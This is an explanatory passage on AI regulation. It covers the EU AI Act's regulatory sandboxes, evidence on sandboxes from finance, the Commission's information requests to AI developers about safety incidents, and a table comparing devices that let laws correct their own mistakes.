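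A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. A company in one of the AI Act's sandboxes agrees on a plan with the authority and does not face fines under the act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The regulator can see where the rules fit badly before it enforces them on everyone.

Most of the evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering it. Sandboxes seem to help the firms that take part, but this does not show that regulators wrote better rules as a result. A firm that has worked closely with officials may also gain influence over them.

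The EU is still setting up its sandboxes. According to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, the Commission consulted on draft rules for them in December 2025 and made them a priority for 2026. The 2026 amendment gave member states an extra year to open a sandbox and let the AI Office run its own for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

A regulator can learn from a sandbox only about companies that volunteer, and a developer with a dangerous problem is unlikely to disclose it. Powers to compel companies to provide information fill part of that gap. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices.

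### The devices compared

| Device | Mistakes it corrects | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | Wrong numbers, or missing items in existing categories | Months, once officials decide to act | Less public scrutiny, and lobbying of officials |
| Scheduled review | Mistakes nobody has complained about | Years, and often followed by a new law | Staff time, and the risk of a formality |
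| Sunset clause | Rules that have stopped being useful | On a fixed date | Uncertainty, and the loss of good rules |
| Sunrise clause | Duties that start before standards or agencies are ready | When the condition is met | Unclear start dates, and delay by opponents |
| Purpose clause | Cases that the text leaves open | When a court decides | Disputes over what the purpose is |
| General clause | Situations nobody foresaw | Months to decades, case by case | Uncertainty for firms, and power for judges |
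| Technology-neutral wording | New products that do the same job | Immediate, if the wording fits | Vagueness, and a false sense of security |
| Technical standards | Outdated methods of compliance | Usually years | Influence for industry, and late delivery |
| Regulatory sandbox | Rules that are impractical for new products | One trial at a time | Staff time, and favours to participants |
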